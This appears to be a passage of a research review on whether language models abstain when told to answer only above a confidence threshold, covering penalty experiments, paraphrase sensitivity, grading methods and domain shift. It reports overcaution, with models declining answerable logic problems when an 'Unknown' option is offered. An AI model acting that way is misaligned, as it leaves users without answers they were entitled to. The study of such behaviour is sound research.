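Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, had already found the same gap in much larger models. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the three families, and told the models how many points they would get for each outcome. Refusing always scored 0.

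In the most extreme setting, a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score, however confident the model was. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models still refused only 6% to 42% of the time. The researchers then replaced the question with a bare gamble that had the same four choices and the same points, in 100 different wordings. The models now refused 93% to 99% of the time, which shows that they could apply the scoring rule when there was no question to solve.

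At a less extreme setting, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 8, so answering made sense only above 89% confidence. Refusing every GPQA question would have scored 0. The six models averaged:

- −3.66 points per question when the prompt mentioned neither the points nor refusing;
- −3.47 when it mentioned both;
- −3.43 when it also told them to answer, estimate their confidence and work out the expected score, all in one reply;
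- −1.31 when the researchers put those three steps in separate prompts and passed the results along.

Putting the steps in separate prompts helped a great deal, but listing them within one prompt hardly helped, and a line in a system prompt is like the second case. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored below zero on GPQA under every version of the prompt and did best with separate prompts, so reasoning at length before answering did not remove the problem.

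*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* used a test called RiskEval with a wider range of penalties, from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained at nearly the same rate across the whole range, and the confidence they reported also stayed nearly the same.

The strongest evidence comes from ten models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard expert-level questions, at penalties of 10 or more. The break-even probability is 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%, so it should have declined most of the questions. Its decisions matched what its confidence and the penalty implied only 26% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode had an average stated confidence of 76%, and its decisions matched 12% of the time.

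When the researchers applied the rule to the models' reported confidence themselves, all ten models scored higher, but none scored above zero, the score for abstaining every time. So some of the loss came from overconfidence, and the rest came from the models' failure to act on the confidence they reported. However, the confidence a model reports may not be the estimate it uses to decide, in which case the mismatch would be smaller than it looks.

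In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The prompt offered 0 points for "I don't know" and told the models to maximize their expected reward. The models almost never abstained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and never did in about 70,000 replies on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Between 6% and 36% of their MedQA answers were wrong, so at a penalty of 100 they lost roughly 5 to 35 points per question, when abstaining would have scored 0.

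Models can be right to abstain rarely on questions this easy. They got 85% to 96% of the GSM8K problems right, and with a penalty of 1, abstaining is justified only below 50% confidence. With a penalty of 100, answering requires 99% confidence, so their accuracy no longer justifies rare abstention.

In one GSM8K reply, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous and that a wrong answer would lose 5 points, and it gave "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then continued "But if forced to choose..." and produced a wrong number, although nothing in the prompt forced it to choose.

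Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. In their GPQA results, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are far too small for a penalty that large, but they show that at least two models responded to it when the questions were hard.

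### An "Unknown" option under any name

The penalty experiments show models answering when they should abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows them making the opposite error. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false given some statements. When the researchers added a third option, "Unknown", which was never correct, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems on average. Accuracy over all the problems fell by about 20 points.

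The option's name made little difference. Calling it "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the share of problems on which a model chose it by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." The option's position in the list also made little difference.

This is good evidence that an extra option can prompt abstention by itself, which supports the view that models react to form. It is also slightly encouraging for durability, because the models responded to the presence of the extra option even when its name was completely changed.

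Ling and colleagues go further and argue that the models could answer the problems they declined. When they removed the extra option and asked those problems again, the models got about 66% right. But guessing between true and false gets 50% right on average, so the models would score about 66% if they could solve about a third of those problems and guessed the rest. The models therefore declined some problems they could solve, but also many they could not reliably solve.

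The accuracy figures support the same point. Before the researchers added the option, the models answered an average of 79% of the problems correctly and 21% incorrectly. Afterwards, they answered 60% correctly and 6% incorrectly. If the models would otherwise have answered as before, their targeting scores lie between 0.18 and 0.49 for the six combinations of model and problem set. Most of these scores are as high as the I-CALM prompt's score on PopQA. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on a separate set of problems that had no determinable answer.

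The form of the prompt can determine how often a model abstains, while something closer to knowledge helps determine which questions it declines. A rise in abstention therefore doesn't prove that the model is applying the threshold, but abstentions triggered by an option to abstain aren't necessarily random.

This habit may come partly from instruction tuning. In small Gemma models, the instruction-tuned versions chose the extra option more often than the untuned ones, though the gap largely closed in bigger models. Ling and colleagues suggest that training does not distinguish "this cannot be answered" from "I can't work this out", so the model never learns to. When they asked the models why they had abstained, the explanations cited the problem rather than the model's own limits at least 94.6% of the time, although every problem was answerable.

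### Frontier models that did respond to the threshold

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their work. In its case study, four frontier models received the scoring rule in the prompt, and all abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon took the rule's wording from this study, so a difference in phrasing cannot explain why the small models did not respond.

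The four models still did badly by the rule's standard. Moon reproduces their scores on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3 points at the 75% threshold and 9 points at the 90% threshold.

| Model | Score at 75% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
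| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The scores also limit how accurate the given answers could have been. If c is the share of questions answered and a is the share of those answers that were right, the average score at the 90% threshold is c × (a − 9(1 − a)), or c × (10a − 9). Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50, so a equals 0.9 − 0.15/c. Since c cannot exceed 1, at most 75% of its answers were right, and fewer if it abstained at all. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 80% for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt had asked for answers that were at least 90% likely to be right.

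These results are consistent with the looser form of the two-step view, in which the cut-off is not exact, but not with the claim that models ignore the threshold altogether.

Scores alone do not show how these models differ from the small ones. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Moon found that the released OLMo 3 scored −0.36 at the 75% threshold and −1.17 at 90%, close to GPT-5's scores on the full set. But OLMo 3 abstained on 88% and 86% of the questions, respectively, and all 24 answers it gave at the 75% threshold were wrong. Abstention did not rise with the threshold for OLMo 3 or for the other three released models in Moon's main group.

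### Why the experiments disagree

The table lists the tests in which researchers raised a threshold, a penalty or a reward. "Recall" means short factual questions, and "exam" means questions that usually take some working out.

| Source | Models | Questions | What the prompt stated | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four, from 27B up | Recall, multiple choice | Threshold, with steps for applying it | Rose in all four |
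| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Recall, short answer | Threshold, which was also the reward for abstaining | Rose in all four |
| Moon | 12 checkpoints, 3B to 8B | Recall, short answer | The same | Flat or slightly down |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Recall, short answer | Points, with a reward for abstaining | Flat |
| Wu and colleagues | Six commercial models | Exam, multiple choice | Points, with 0 for refusing | Rose, but too little |
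| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* | Ten, small to large | Exam | Points, with 0 for abstaining | Nearly flat |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11, mostly large | Exam | Points, with 0 for abstaining | Flat on two sets, rose for some models on GPQA |

Model size explains part of the pattern. The cleanest comparison available is between Moon's checkpoints and the four frontier models, because the wording of the rule and the kind of question were the same. Larger models within a family also scored higher when Moon supplied the probability. OLMo 2 rose from 0.01 at 7 billion parameters to 0.25 at 32 billion, and Qwen3 rose from 0.15 at 8 billion to 0.46 at 14 billion. But up to 32 billion parameters, size did not improve the models' decisions about their own answers. The 32-billion version of OLMo 2 abstained on 40% of questions when the threshold was 50% and on 37% when it was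 90%.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o appears in three of the studies and behaved differently in each. Its abstention depended strongly on the threshold in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. It responded moderately to penalties on GPQA and not at all on MedQA in the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, and in the tests by Wu and colleagues, announcing the points barely changed its score. The model was the same, give or take a version, so the prompt or the questions must account for the difference. (The frontier models in these tests also have successors by now, which may respond more strongly.)

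The kind of question is one possible explanation. The larger models responded most on recall questions, where a model either has the fact or lacks it. On exam questions they usually reasoned to an answer and then gave it, as DeepSeek-V3 did in the example above. Difficulty also matters, since the same 11 models that never abstained on MedQA sometimes did on GPQA. But difficulty is not the full explanation, because abstention stayed nearly flat on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still.

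Answer format has a large effect on how often models abstain. The extra option accounted for 34.5% of replies on true/false problems, but only between 0.2% and 7.4% on multiple-choice questions. The lettered choices alone don't explain this difference, because abstention stayed about as high when Ling and colleagues added them to the true/false problems. There is much less evidence that format affects whether a model responds to a higher threshold, and the table includes responsive models under both short answers and multiple choice.

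The way the prompt expresses the stakes may matter more. In both studies where abstention rose in every model, the prompt stated the threshold. Where abstention was flat in large models, the prompt gave point values, and the model had to work out the threshold from them. Wu and colleagues found that models seldom did such a calculation unless a separate prompt was devoted to it. This explanation fits the table fairly well, but no study in it tested both kinds of prompt on the same large model with the same questions.

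Of the possible explanations, Moon considers the reward for abstaining most directly. Three of the four studies that used points gave 0 for abstaining. That does not change the best decision, but a model that reacts to wording might abstain less often when abstaining earns "0 points" than when it counts as "75% correct". In the experiments by Zong and colleagues, mentioning a reward for abstaining mattered more than its size. Moon's checkpoints behaved similarly. Adding the rule with a threshold of 50% raised abstention from 4% to 24%, but raising the threshold further, which also raised the reward, did not increase abstention.

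This explains the flat results with small models and some of the low abstention when the reward was 0. It does not explain the results for the frontier models in the *Nature* study, which were offered a reward at every threshold and still abstained more as the number grew. Those models responded to the number itself, but far too weakly to follow the rule.

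## What happens when the instruction or the question is reworded

A model that follows a rule should make the same decisions however the developer words it. Moon tested this by keeping the threshold at 75% and changing the wording around it. The 12 small checkpoints from the main test received the same 500 questions under each version, and the table shows their average abstention rate.

| Version | Content | Abstention |
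|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Abstain below 75%; abstaining earns 75% of the score for a right answer | 20% |
| Point penalties | Same cut-off, with 3 points lost for a mistake, 1 gained for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Paraphrase A | Same cut-off and scores, with "I don't know" as the reply below 75% | 35% |
| Paraphrase B | Same cut-off, no scores: answer only if more than 75% sure, "Otherwise, abstain" | 10% |
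| Brevity line | Original rule, with "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question | 9% |
| Bare permission | No cut-off: say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer | 55% |

The first four versions are paraphrases that call for the same decisions, yet abstention still ranged from 10% to 35% across them. That 25-point gap is more than four times the 5.5-point difference between thresholds of 50% and 90% in the original wording.

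The last two versions change the instruction's content. One keeps the rule but adds a request for brevity, which roughly halved abstention even though length has nothing to do with certainty. The other drops the threshold and simply permits the models to abstain. They did so far more often than when explicitly told to abstain below 75% certainty.

The three versions that specify "I don't know" as the reply produced the three highest abstention rates. This helps explain the large effect of the abstention line, which both specifies a reply and rules out longer ones. Specifying the reply is the likelier cause, because the brevity line restricts the reply and lowered abstention, while bare permission specifies a reply without restricting others and raised it. But this doesn't fully explain the results, since the point-penalty version also specifies "I don't know" and its rate was only 4 points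 above the original's.

Rewording affected some models more than the averages over 12 checkpoints show. The released OLMo 3 7B abstained on 98% of questions under paraphrase A and 7% under paraphrase B. It abstained on 62% under the original rule, and on 3% when the brevity line was placed in front. Moon counted these abstentions with a first-sentence keyword rule. Random variation is much too small to explain the differences. When Moon drew random replies, the abstention rate of each of the four released models changed by less than 5 points.

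Moon also gave OLMo 3 a version that stated the points but not the threshold, so the model had to work out the threshold itself. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, which implies a 75% threshold, OLMo 3 abstained on 58% of questions, close to the 62% under the original rule. With a 1-point penalty, which implies a 50% threshold, it abstained on 60%, compared with 79% under the original rule. As the penalty rose from 1 point to 4, abstention under the points-only version fell from 60% to 54%, when it should have risen. The close match at 75% was apparently a coincidence, and testing only that threshold would have wrongly suggested that the instruction survives this rewording.

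### A prompt that worked only after rewording

Larger models can be just as sensitive. In the threshold experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt that worked on the other three models failed on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions up to a threshold of 80%, and on about 34% above that. At a threshold of 100% it should have abstained practically every time, because no model can be more than 100% confident. (The researchers also report that the threshold had no statistically significant effect under this prompt. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from under 5% to 34%, but the response was weak either way.)

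They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases that kept the meaning and the answer format. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. They used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate (100%) for the main experiment, so Gemma's cut-off in the earlier comparison of the four models comes from that one prompt.

The text that worked is very close to the text that failed. In the original, option 5 "means you wish to seek the advice of an oracle LLM", and in the replacement it "signals you wish to access an oracle LLM for help". The original ordered the model not to output its confidence rating yet, and the replacement asked it to keep the rating to itself. A developer comparing the two would have had no obvious reason to expect only one to work.

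The result is a poor guide to whether an instruction survives rewording, because the researchers chose the best of 20 paraphrases based on how Gemma responded to them. That was reasonable for studying how confidence affects abstention, and they describe the choice openly. But a developer who edits an instruction gets a wording that hasn't been selected this way, and 7 of the 20 paraphrases failed the researchers' own criterion, as did the original. If the 20 were a random sample of reasonable wordings, the share of such wordings that would pass could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Even that range may be too narrow, because one model wrote all 20 as variations on one text.

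A prompt that made Gemma abstain on every question at every threshold would also have met the bar, with a score of 100%. Under the chosen prompt, Gemma did better than that, abstaining more often as the threshold rose and less often when it was more confident. The count of 13 does not show how many of the other prompts did the same.

Kumaran and colleagues used a single wording for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models' strong response to the threshold might hold across 20 paraphrases, or it might depend on the wording that happened to be chosen.

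### Adding pressure to an instruction

A developer might also try to strengthen a weak instruction with warnings and pleas. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested an extreme example of this on models that take images as well as text. They collected 2,079 questions, some from illustrated science and engineering exams and the rest about long documents. They altered almost half of the questions to make them unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image or asking about a year the document does not cover. The right response to these is to abstain.

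The standard prompt had no instruction about abstaining. The extreme version added a paragraph with a warning of "extreme negative impacts" from any wrong answer and the statement "I will be imprisoned and fined for creating a subpar QA system". It ended with an instruction to answer "I Don't Know" whenever the model was unsure.

| Model | Questions | Unanswerable: abstained, standard | Unanswerable: abstained, extreme | Answerable: right, standard | Answerable: right, extreme |
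|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exam | 1% | 42% | 61% | 60% |
| | Documents | 17% | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | Exam | 5% | 37% | 68% | 62% |
| | Documents | 2% | 54% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Exam | 4% | 18% | 50% | 47% |
| | Documents | 4% | 38% | 58% | 60% |

The gain is large and the losses are mostly small, though GPT-5 lost more than 6 points on the answerable exam questions. The added paragraph's effect was also fairly selective, since the published rates imply that Claude declined only about 5% of the answerable exam questions, compared with 42% of the unanswerable ones.

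This experiment tests adding an instruction, not rewording one. The added paragraph permits the model to abstain, specifies a reply, raises the stakes with a threat of prison, and pleads with the model. The experiment does not separate the effects of these parts, so permission to abstain might have worked as well on its own.

The same study tested a second instruction on Claude, asking it to reason step by step about which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. On the exam questions, this calmer instruction beat the extreme version on both measures, with 63% abstention on the unanswerable questions and 64% right on the answerable ones. On the documents, it raised abstention to 83%, but Claude got only 46% of the answerable questions right, compared with 65% under the extreme version. The two instructions differ in more than tone, so the comparison provides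 little evidence about the effect of paraphrase alone. It does show that an instruction that works better on one set of questions can lead to fewer correct answers on another.

### What paraphrases leave unchanged

Rewording a prompt leaves some of a model's behavior unchanged. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury wrote a prompt for sorting short news articles into four categories, then three paraphrases with identical requirements. The model had to return the category in JSON, a structured text format that software can read, along with phrases copied from the article. They ran eight open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 articles, three times per prompt.

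In seven of the eight models, the category chosen under a paraphrase matched the one chosen under the original prompt for 83% to 96% of articles. The format was much less stable. Qwen2.5 7B produced readable JSON for 99% of articles under the original prompt and 98% under one paraphrase, but only 31% under each of the other two. Llama 3 8B produced it for 95% under the original prompt, 15% and 28% under two paraphrases, and 96% under the third. Chance played little part in this, since when the researchers repeated the original prompt, Qwen2.5 was consistent in producing readable JSON across all three runs for 98% of articles.

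The eighth model was OLMo 3 7B, which swung from 98% to 7% in Moon's test. Its categories matched for only 20% to 35% of articles. But repeating the identical prompt three times gave a stable category for only 34% of articles, so the paraphrases cannot be the main cause of the mismatches.

News sorting has little to do with hallucination, and it is an easy task. Few articles about a football match could pass for business news, so wording can rarely change the decision. Whether to answer an obscure factual question is often a close call, so the 83% to 96% agreement probably overestimates what an abstention instruction would achieve. Ling and colleagues' test is a closer parallel and also suggests some stability, since renaming the "Unknown" option hardly changed how often models chose it.

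An abstention instruction covers both when a model should decline to answer and how it should word the reply. If the instruction or question is reworded, the model might be just as reluctant to answer but express this differently. Software that looks for the exact words "I abstain" would then pass the reply on to the user as an answer.

### Changing the form of the question

A model's answers can change with the form of the question, so users could still get inconsistent results even if an instruction worked identically under every wording. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where two versions of a prompt produce different answers to the same question. This can be widespread even when the versions are equally accurate overall.

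One study tested 16 models on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. Its changes to the prompts included adding worked examples or instructions and, in its main illustration, shuffling the options. These changes affect how the question is presented more than its wording, so the results are only indirect evidence of what happens when a user asks the same question in other words.

Ganesh and colleagues use two measures. Ambiguity is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. Self-consistency is the probability that two versions picked at random lead to the same answer to a given question. Suppose a model chooses option A under nine versions and option B under one. The question counts as ambiguous, but 36 of the 45 possible pairs of versions agree, so self-consistency is 0.8, which is just enough for the researchers to class the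 answer as independent of the prompt. They would class it as sensitive to the prompt if the split were eight to two, because only 29 pairs would agree and self-consistency would be 0.64. Trying more versions can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so ambiguity figures are comparable only when the number of versions is similar.

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, three older open models (GPT-NeoX 20B, Pythia 12B and Bloom 7.1B) got 28% to 29% right. Their accuracy varied by well under one percentage point between versions, but ambiguity was between 50% and 56%. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, and switching from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy. A developer who checked only average accuracy would have concluded that the form of the prompt made no difference.

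The pattern was different on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. GPT-NeoX got only 20% of these questions right, but ambiguity was 23%, so most of its errors were persistent. Ganesh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. On the standard form of the question, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version both wrongly chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B changed its answer, but the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline.

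An instruction to abstain when unsure might catch the unstable errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every form of the question is probably confident in it, so a better-worded instruction is unlikely to help. Automatic hallucination detectors have a similar limitation. Ganesh and colleagues found that they mostly detect whether an answer is consistent rather than correct.

Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence that models tend to decline questions on which their answers are unstable. They recorded which of four options each model preferred when it had to answer, then checked whether that option still ranked first among the four when the model could abstain. DeepSeek's preference stayed the same on 92% of the questions it went on to answer, compared with 67% of those it declined. The figures were 90% and 77% for Qwen, and 78% and 67% for Gemma. This is encouraging, but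 the comparison changed only the instruction, not the question. On a third of the questions DeepSeek declined, the new prompt also changed which option it preferred.

Neither experiment measured whether a model that abstains on a question still abstains when the question is reworded. The models in the prompt-multiplicity study had to pick an option, and Kumaran and colleagues did not reword their questions.

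When a model is told to rely only on supplied documents and software searches for them automatically, rewording the prompt can also change which documents the search finds. The model may then follow the instruction perfectly and still give a different answer. Ganesh and colleagues found that such retrieval can reduce hallucinations overall while adding this inconsistency.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

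Some of these differences may come from how evaluators score the responses. If one wording leads a model to write "I don't know" and another leads it to write a paragraph that never answers the question, a keyword search would catch only the first.

This problem appears in Moon's data. Under the original 75% rule, the language-model grader classed about 20% of replies as abstentions. About 13% of replies stated the abstention in the first sentence, and the other 8% did not. Some of these undeclared abstentions were not deliberate, since about a quarter of those from the released OLMo 3 were replies that had hit the length limit. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was undeclared, so the keyword rule found almost none. Once the prompt included the abstention line, the grader and the keyword rule disagreed on only 0.4% of replies. Keyword searches therefore favor prompts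 that specify the wording of an abstention.

This bias is too small to explain the main results. When abstentions were counted by the keyword rule, the abstention line raised them from 14% to 91%, a slightly larger jump than the language-model grader found. Grading also can't plausibly explain the gap between paraphrases of the instruction for OLMo 3, which abstained 98% of the time under paraphrase A and 7% under paraphrase B. Undeclared abstentions made up 14% of its replies under the original instruction, and adding that many to the figure for paraphrase B would raise it only to 21%.

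The objection applies even less to Gemma. Gemma had to reply with a single number, and 5 always meant abstaining, so the researchers had nothing to interpret. At the highest thresholds, changing the wording still raised its abstention rate from about a third of questions to all of them.

The other two studies' results are more likely to depend on how answers were measured. Madhusudhan and colleagues searched replies for a list of abstention phrases, but only their extreme prompt gave the model one to use. Under the standard prompt, the search could have missed replies that explained in other words what was missing from an image, which would exaggerate the gain. They describe the list as wide, so the exaggeration may be slight. Ganesh and colleagues took the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, instead of reading its replies. When two options have nearly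 equal probabilities, a trivial change can reverse their order, so the models' written answers might have changed less.

Moon checked both graders against replies labelled by hand. On 240 random replies, the language-model grader matched the final labels 97% of the time and the keyword rule 84%. On 60 replies chosen because the two graders disagreed, the figures were 87% and 10%. This is good evidence for the language-model grader, but the random replies all came from prompts with the original wording of the instruction. If a paraphrase changes the style of the replies, the grader's error rate could also change, and this check would not detect it.

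The choice of grading method can determine finer conclusions. The keyword rule and the grader classified 207 of 1,000 replies from the released OLMo 3 differently. In 143 of these, the grader counted the reply as an abstention and the keyword rule counted it as an answer. In the other 64, the model declared an abstention in its first sentence and then, according to the grader, answered anyway. With 3 points lost per error, the model's average score was −0.23 under one method and −0.54 under the other, and the classification of abstentions accounts for most of the difference.

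The choice of grading method also affects the evidence on whether models follow a rule. In the OLMo 3 checkpoints, decisions reversed as the threshold changed on 30% to 40% of questions with the language-model grader and 32% to 54% with the keyword rule. In the other three families, the highest rate was 8.6% with the language-model grader and 2.3% with the keyword rule, which found hardly any abstentions there to reverse. Moon also compared how often the checkpoints answered when their stated confidence was above the threshold and when it was below. With the language-model grader, they answered about 6 percentage points more often when it was above, as the threshold rule requires, but with the keyword rule they answered about 3 points less often.

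## What happens on new subjects and new kinds of question

An unedited instruction can stop working when users start asking about a new subject. A developer might instruct a phone-contract assistant not to guess, then find that customers also ask it about consumer law. Such a domain shift can make the instruction fail in three ways.

The model may know less about the new subject. More of its candidate answers would then be wrong to begin with, so the instruction would have to prevent more errors.

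The model's confidence may also be worse calibrated on new subjects. For example, it may be accurate for film trivia but far too high for tax law.

A model may not recognize that the instruction applies to a new kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" A model can have extensive knowledge of the drug and justified confidence in it, but the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't given. An instruction that begins "If you do not know the answer" doesn't obviously cover information missing from the question.

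### A worked example

Suppose a developer tells a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and the model complies. In the domain where the developer tested the instruction, the model answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 80% of those right. In a new domain, it is again more than 75% sure on 400 of 1,000 questions, but only 50% of its answers are right. In the last column, the model can also answer fewer questions correctly in the new domain, but its confidence falls to match. All the figures are invented.

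| | Home domain | New domain, confidence too high | New domain, confidence falls to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 400 | 400 | 150 |
| Right | 320 | 200 | 120 |
| Wrong | 80 | 200 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 600 | 600 | 850 |
| False-answer rate | 20% | 50% | 20% |

In the middle column, errors rise from 80 to 200 although the model follows the instruction as well as it did in the original domain. Under the scoring rule for that threshold, which gives 0.75 points for abstaining, the model scores 770 in the original domain and 650 in the new one. Abstaining on every question would score 750, so following the instruction is slightly better than always abstaining in the original domain and worse in the new one.

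The last column shows that a model's answers need not become less reliable when it knows less about a subject. If its confidence falls along with its knowledge, users get fewer answers but can trust them as much as before. Answers in the middle column are less reliable because confidence stayed high when knowledge fell.

A developer could easily miss this. The model abstains on 60% of questions in both domains, and abstentions are the part of its behavior that shows up in the logs. The errors appear only when someone checks the answers. (A confidence cut-off in outside software can fail in the same way if the developer calibrates it on one dataset and uses it on another.)

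### One prompt on three sets of factual questions

Zong and colleagues ran the same I-CALM prompt on different sets of questions, so they tested whether an instruction carries over. They used five models and three datasets: PopQA, the easier TriviaQA, and SimpleQA-Verified, a refined set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. For each of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, they compared the full prompt with two shorter versions. The first contained a request for a confidence number and the points given for right and wrong answers. The second added a reward for abstaining but left out the norms of honesty.

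The full prompt had the highest targeting score in 14 of the 15 combinations. This is good evidence that its advantage over the shorter versions extends beyond PopQA, but the size of the benefit did not carry over. Each cell in the table gives the targeting score under I-CALM, followed by the false-answer rate with no instruction and with I-CALM.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
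| GPT-5 mini | 0.44 (53.3% → 35.5%) | 0.17 (14.5% → 13.6%) | 0.11 (87.3% → 87.1%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 (59.3% → 41.9%) | 0.11 (14.8% → 15.6%) | 0.12 (91.7% → 89.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 (44.4% → 32.2%) | 0.07 (7.8% → 8.0%) | 0.09 (72.6% → 69.9%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 (68.3% → 51.5%) | 0.10 (43.4% → 28.0%) | 0.27 (94.5% → 90.8%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.29 (78.0% → 70.5%) | 0.18 (59.3% → 46.3%) | 0.06 (95.9% → 93.4%) |

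The prompt cut GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate by a third on PopQA but changed it by less than one percentage point on the other two datasets.

The stronger models made few errors on TriviaQA and withheld only a small share of them. All five models still gave at least 93% of their right answers, but none withheld more than about a quarter of its errors, compared with 50% to 69% on PopQA. Llama made most of its large improvement on TriviaQA while withholding almost nothing. With the shortest prompt, it answered 99.5% of the questions, and only 28.7% of its answers were wrong. The longer prompt must have led it to give better answers, or answers in a form that the grader accepted more often.

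SimpleQA-Verified had the opposite problem, in that errors were very common. When the prompt included the reward for abstaining but not the norms, GPT-5 mini answered 81% of the questions and got 87% of those answers wrong. Under the announced scoring, it averaged about −0.52 points per question, whereas abstaining every time would have earned 0.4.

Poor calibration explains much of this. The researchers measured the average gap between GPT-5 mini's stated confidence and how often it was right, counting the guesses it had first withheld. Under I-CALM the gap was 4 percentage points on TriviaQA, 10 on PopQA and 41 on SimpleQA-Verified. Most of that last gap must be overconfidence, because the model got so few of the SimpleQA-Verified questions right. This is a real case of the pattern in the middle column of the invented example. The dataset exaggerates the effect, though, because its makers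 chose questions that models tend to get wrong, and a new subject that users bring up would not be selected that way.

The one exception among the 15 combinations was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified. Adding the norms made it withhold 45% of its errors instead of 35%, but it also gave only 67% of its right answers instead of 83%, and its targeting score dropped from 0.18 to 0.12. On PopQA, the same norms had raised its score from 0.42 to 0.48, so the same sentences can help a model on one set of questions and hurt it on another. The loss on SimpleQA-Verified amounts to about 15 answers, because GPT-4o mini knew only about 90 of the 1,000.

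### Well-known and little-known facts

Zong and colleagues also divided PopQA by how well known the facts are, using monthly Wikipedia page views for the thing each question asks about. For two models, they compared the most viewed third of the questions with the least viewed third. This isolates the effect of knowledge better than switching datasets does, because the style of the questions stays the same.

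For GPT-4o mini, I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better on rare facts than on common ones. On rare facts, the model withheld 72% of its errors and gave 85% of its right answers, for a targeting score of 0.57. On common facts, it withheld 58% of its errors and gave 81% of its right answers, for a score of 0.39. But the model's candidate answers were wrong 80% of the time on rare facts, against 47% on common ones. Together, these rates imply that about 57% of the answers it gave on rare facts were wrong, against about 32% on common facts. An instruction can therefore target errors better in a new domain even though a much larger share of the answers given there are wrong.

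On rare facts, the norms mostly made GPT-5 mini more cautious. It withheld 17 percentage points more of its errors, but also 13 points more of its right answers. On common facts, the increases were 13 and 9 points. Calibration was also worse on rare facts, where the gap between confidence and accuracy among the answers it gave was 25 points, compared with 8 on common facts.

These tests all involve only a mild shift. The three datasets consist of short factual questions with one checkable answer. Some of the facts are more obscure than others, but in every dataset the model should abstain when it isn't sure enough of its candidate answer. Zong and colleagues limit their claims to such questions and leave long answers and multi-step questions to later work.

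### Questions with no definite answer

AbstentionBench covers a much larger shift, combining 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance, asks for clarification, corrects a mistaken assumption or otherwise signals that the question has no single definite answer. Their main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains when it should.

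The questions fall into six scenarios. The table paraphrases an example of each and gives the recall of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it is given no special instruction to abstain.

| Why the model should abstain | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| The question assumes something false | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
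| The answer may have changed since training | What is the current audience score of a television series? | 95% |
| The answer depends on opinion | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| The supplied context lacks a needed fact | What happens at the university every February? (The text mentions only other months.) | 69% |
| The user's meaning is unclear | When did "we" last miss the basketball tournament? | 82% |

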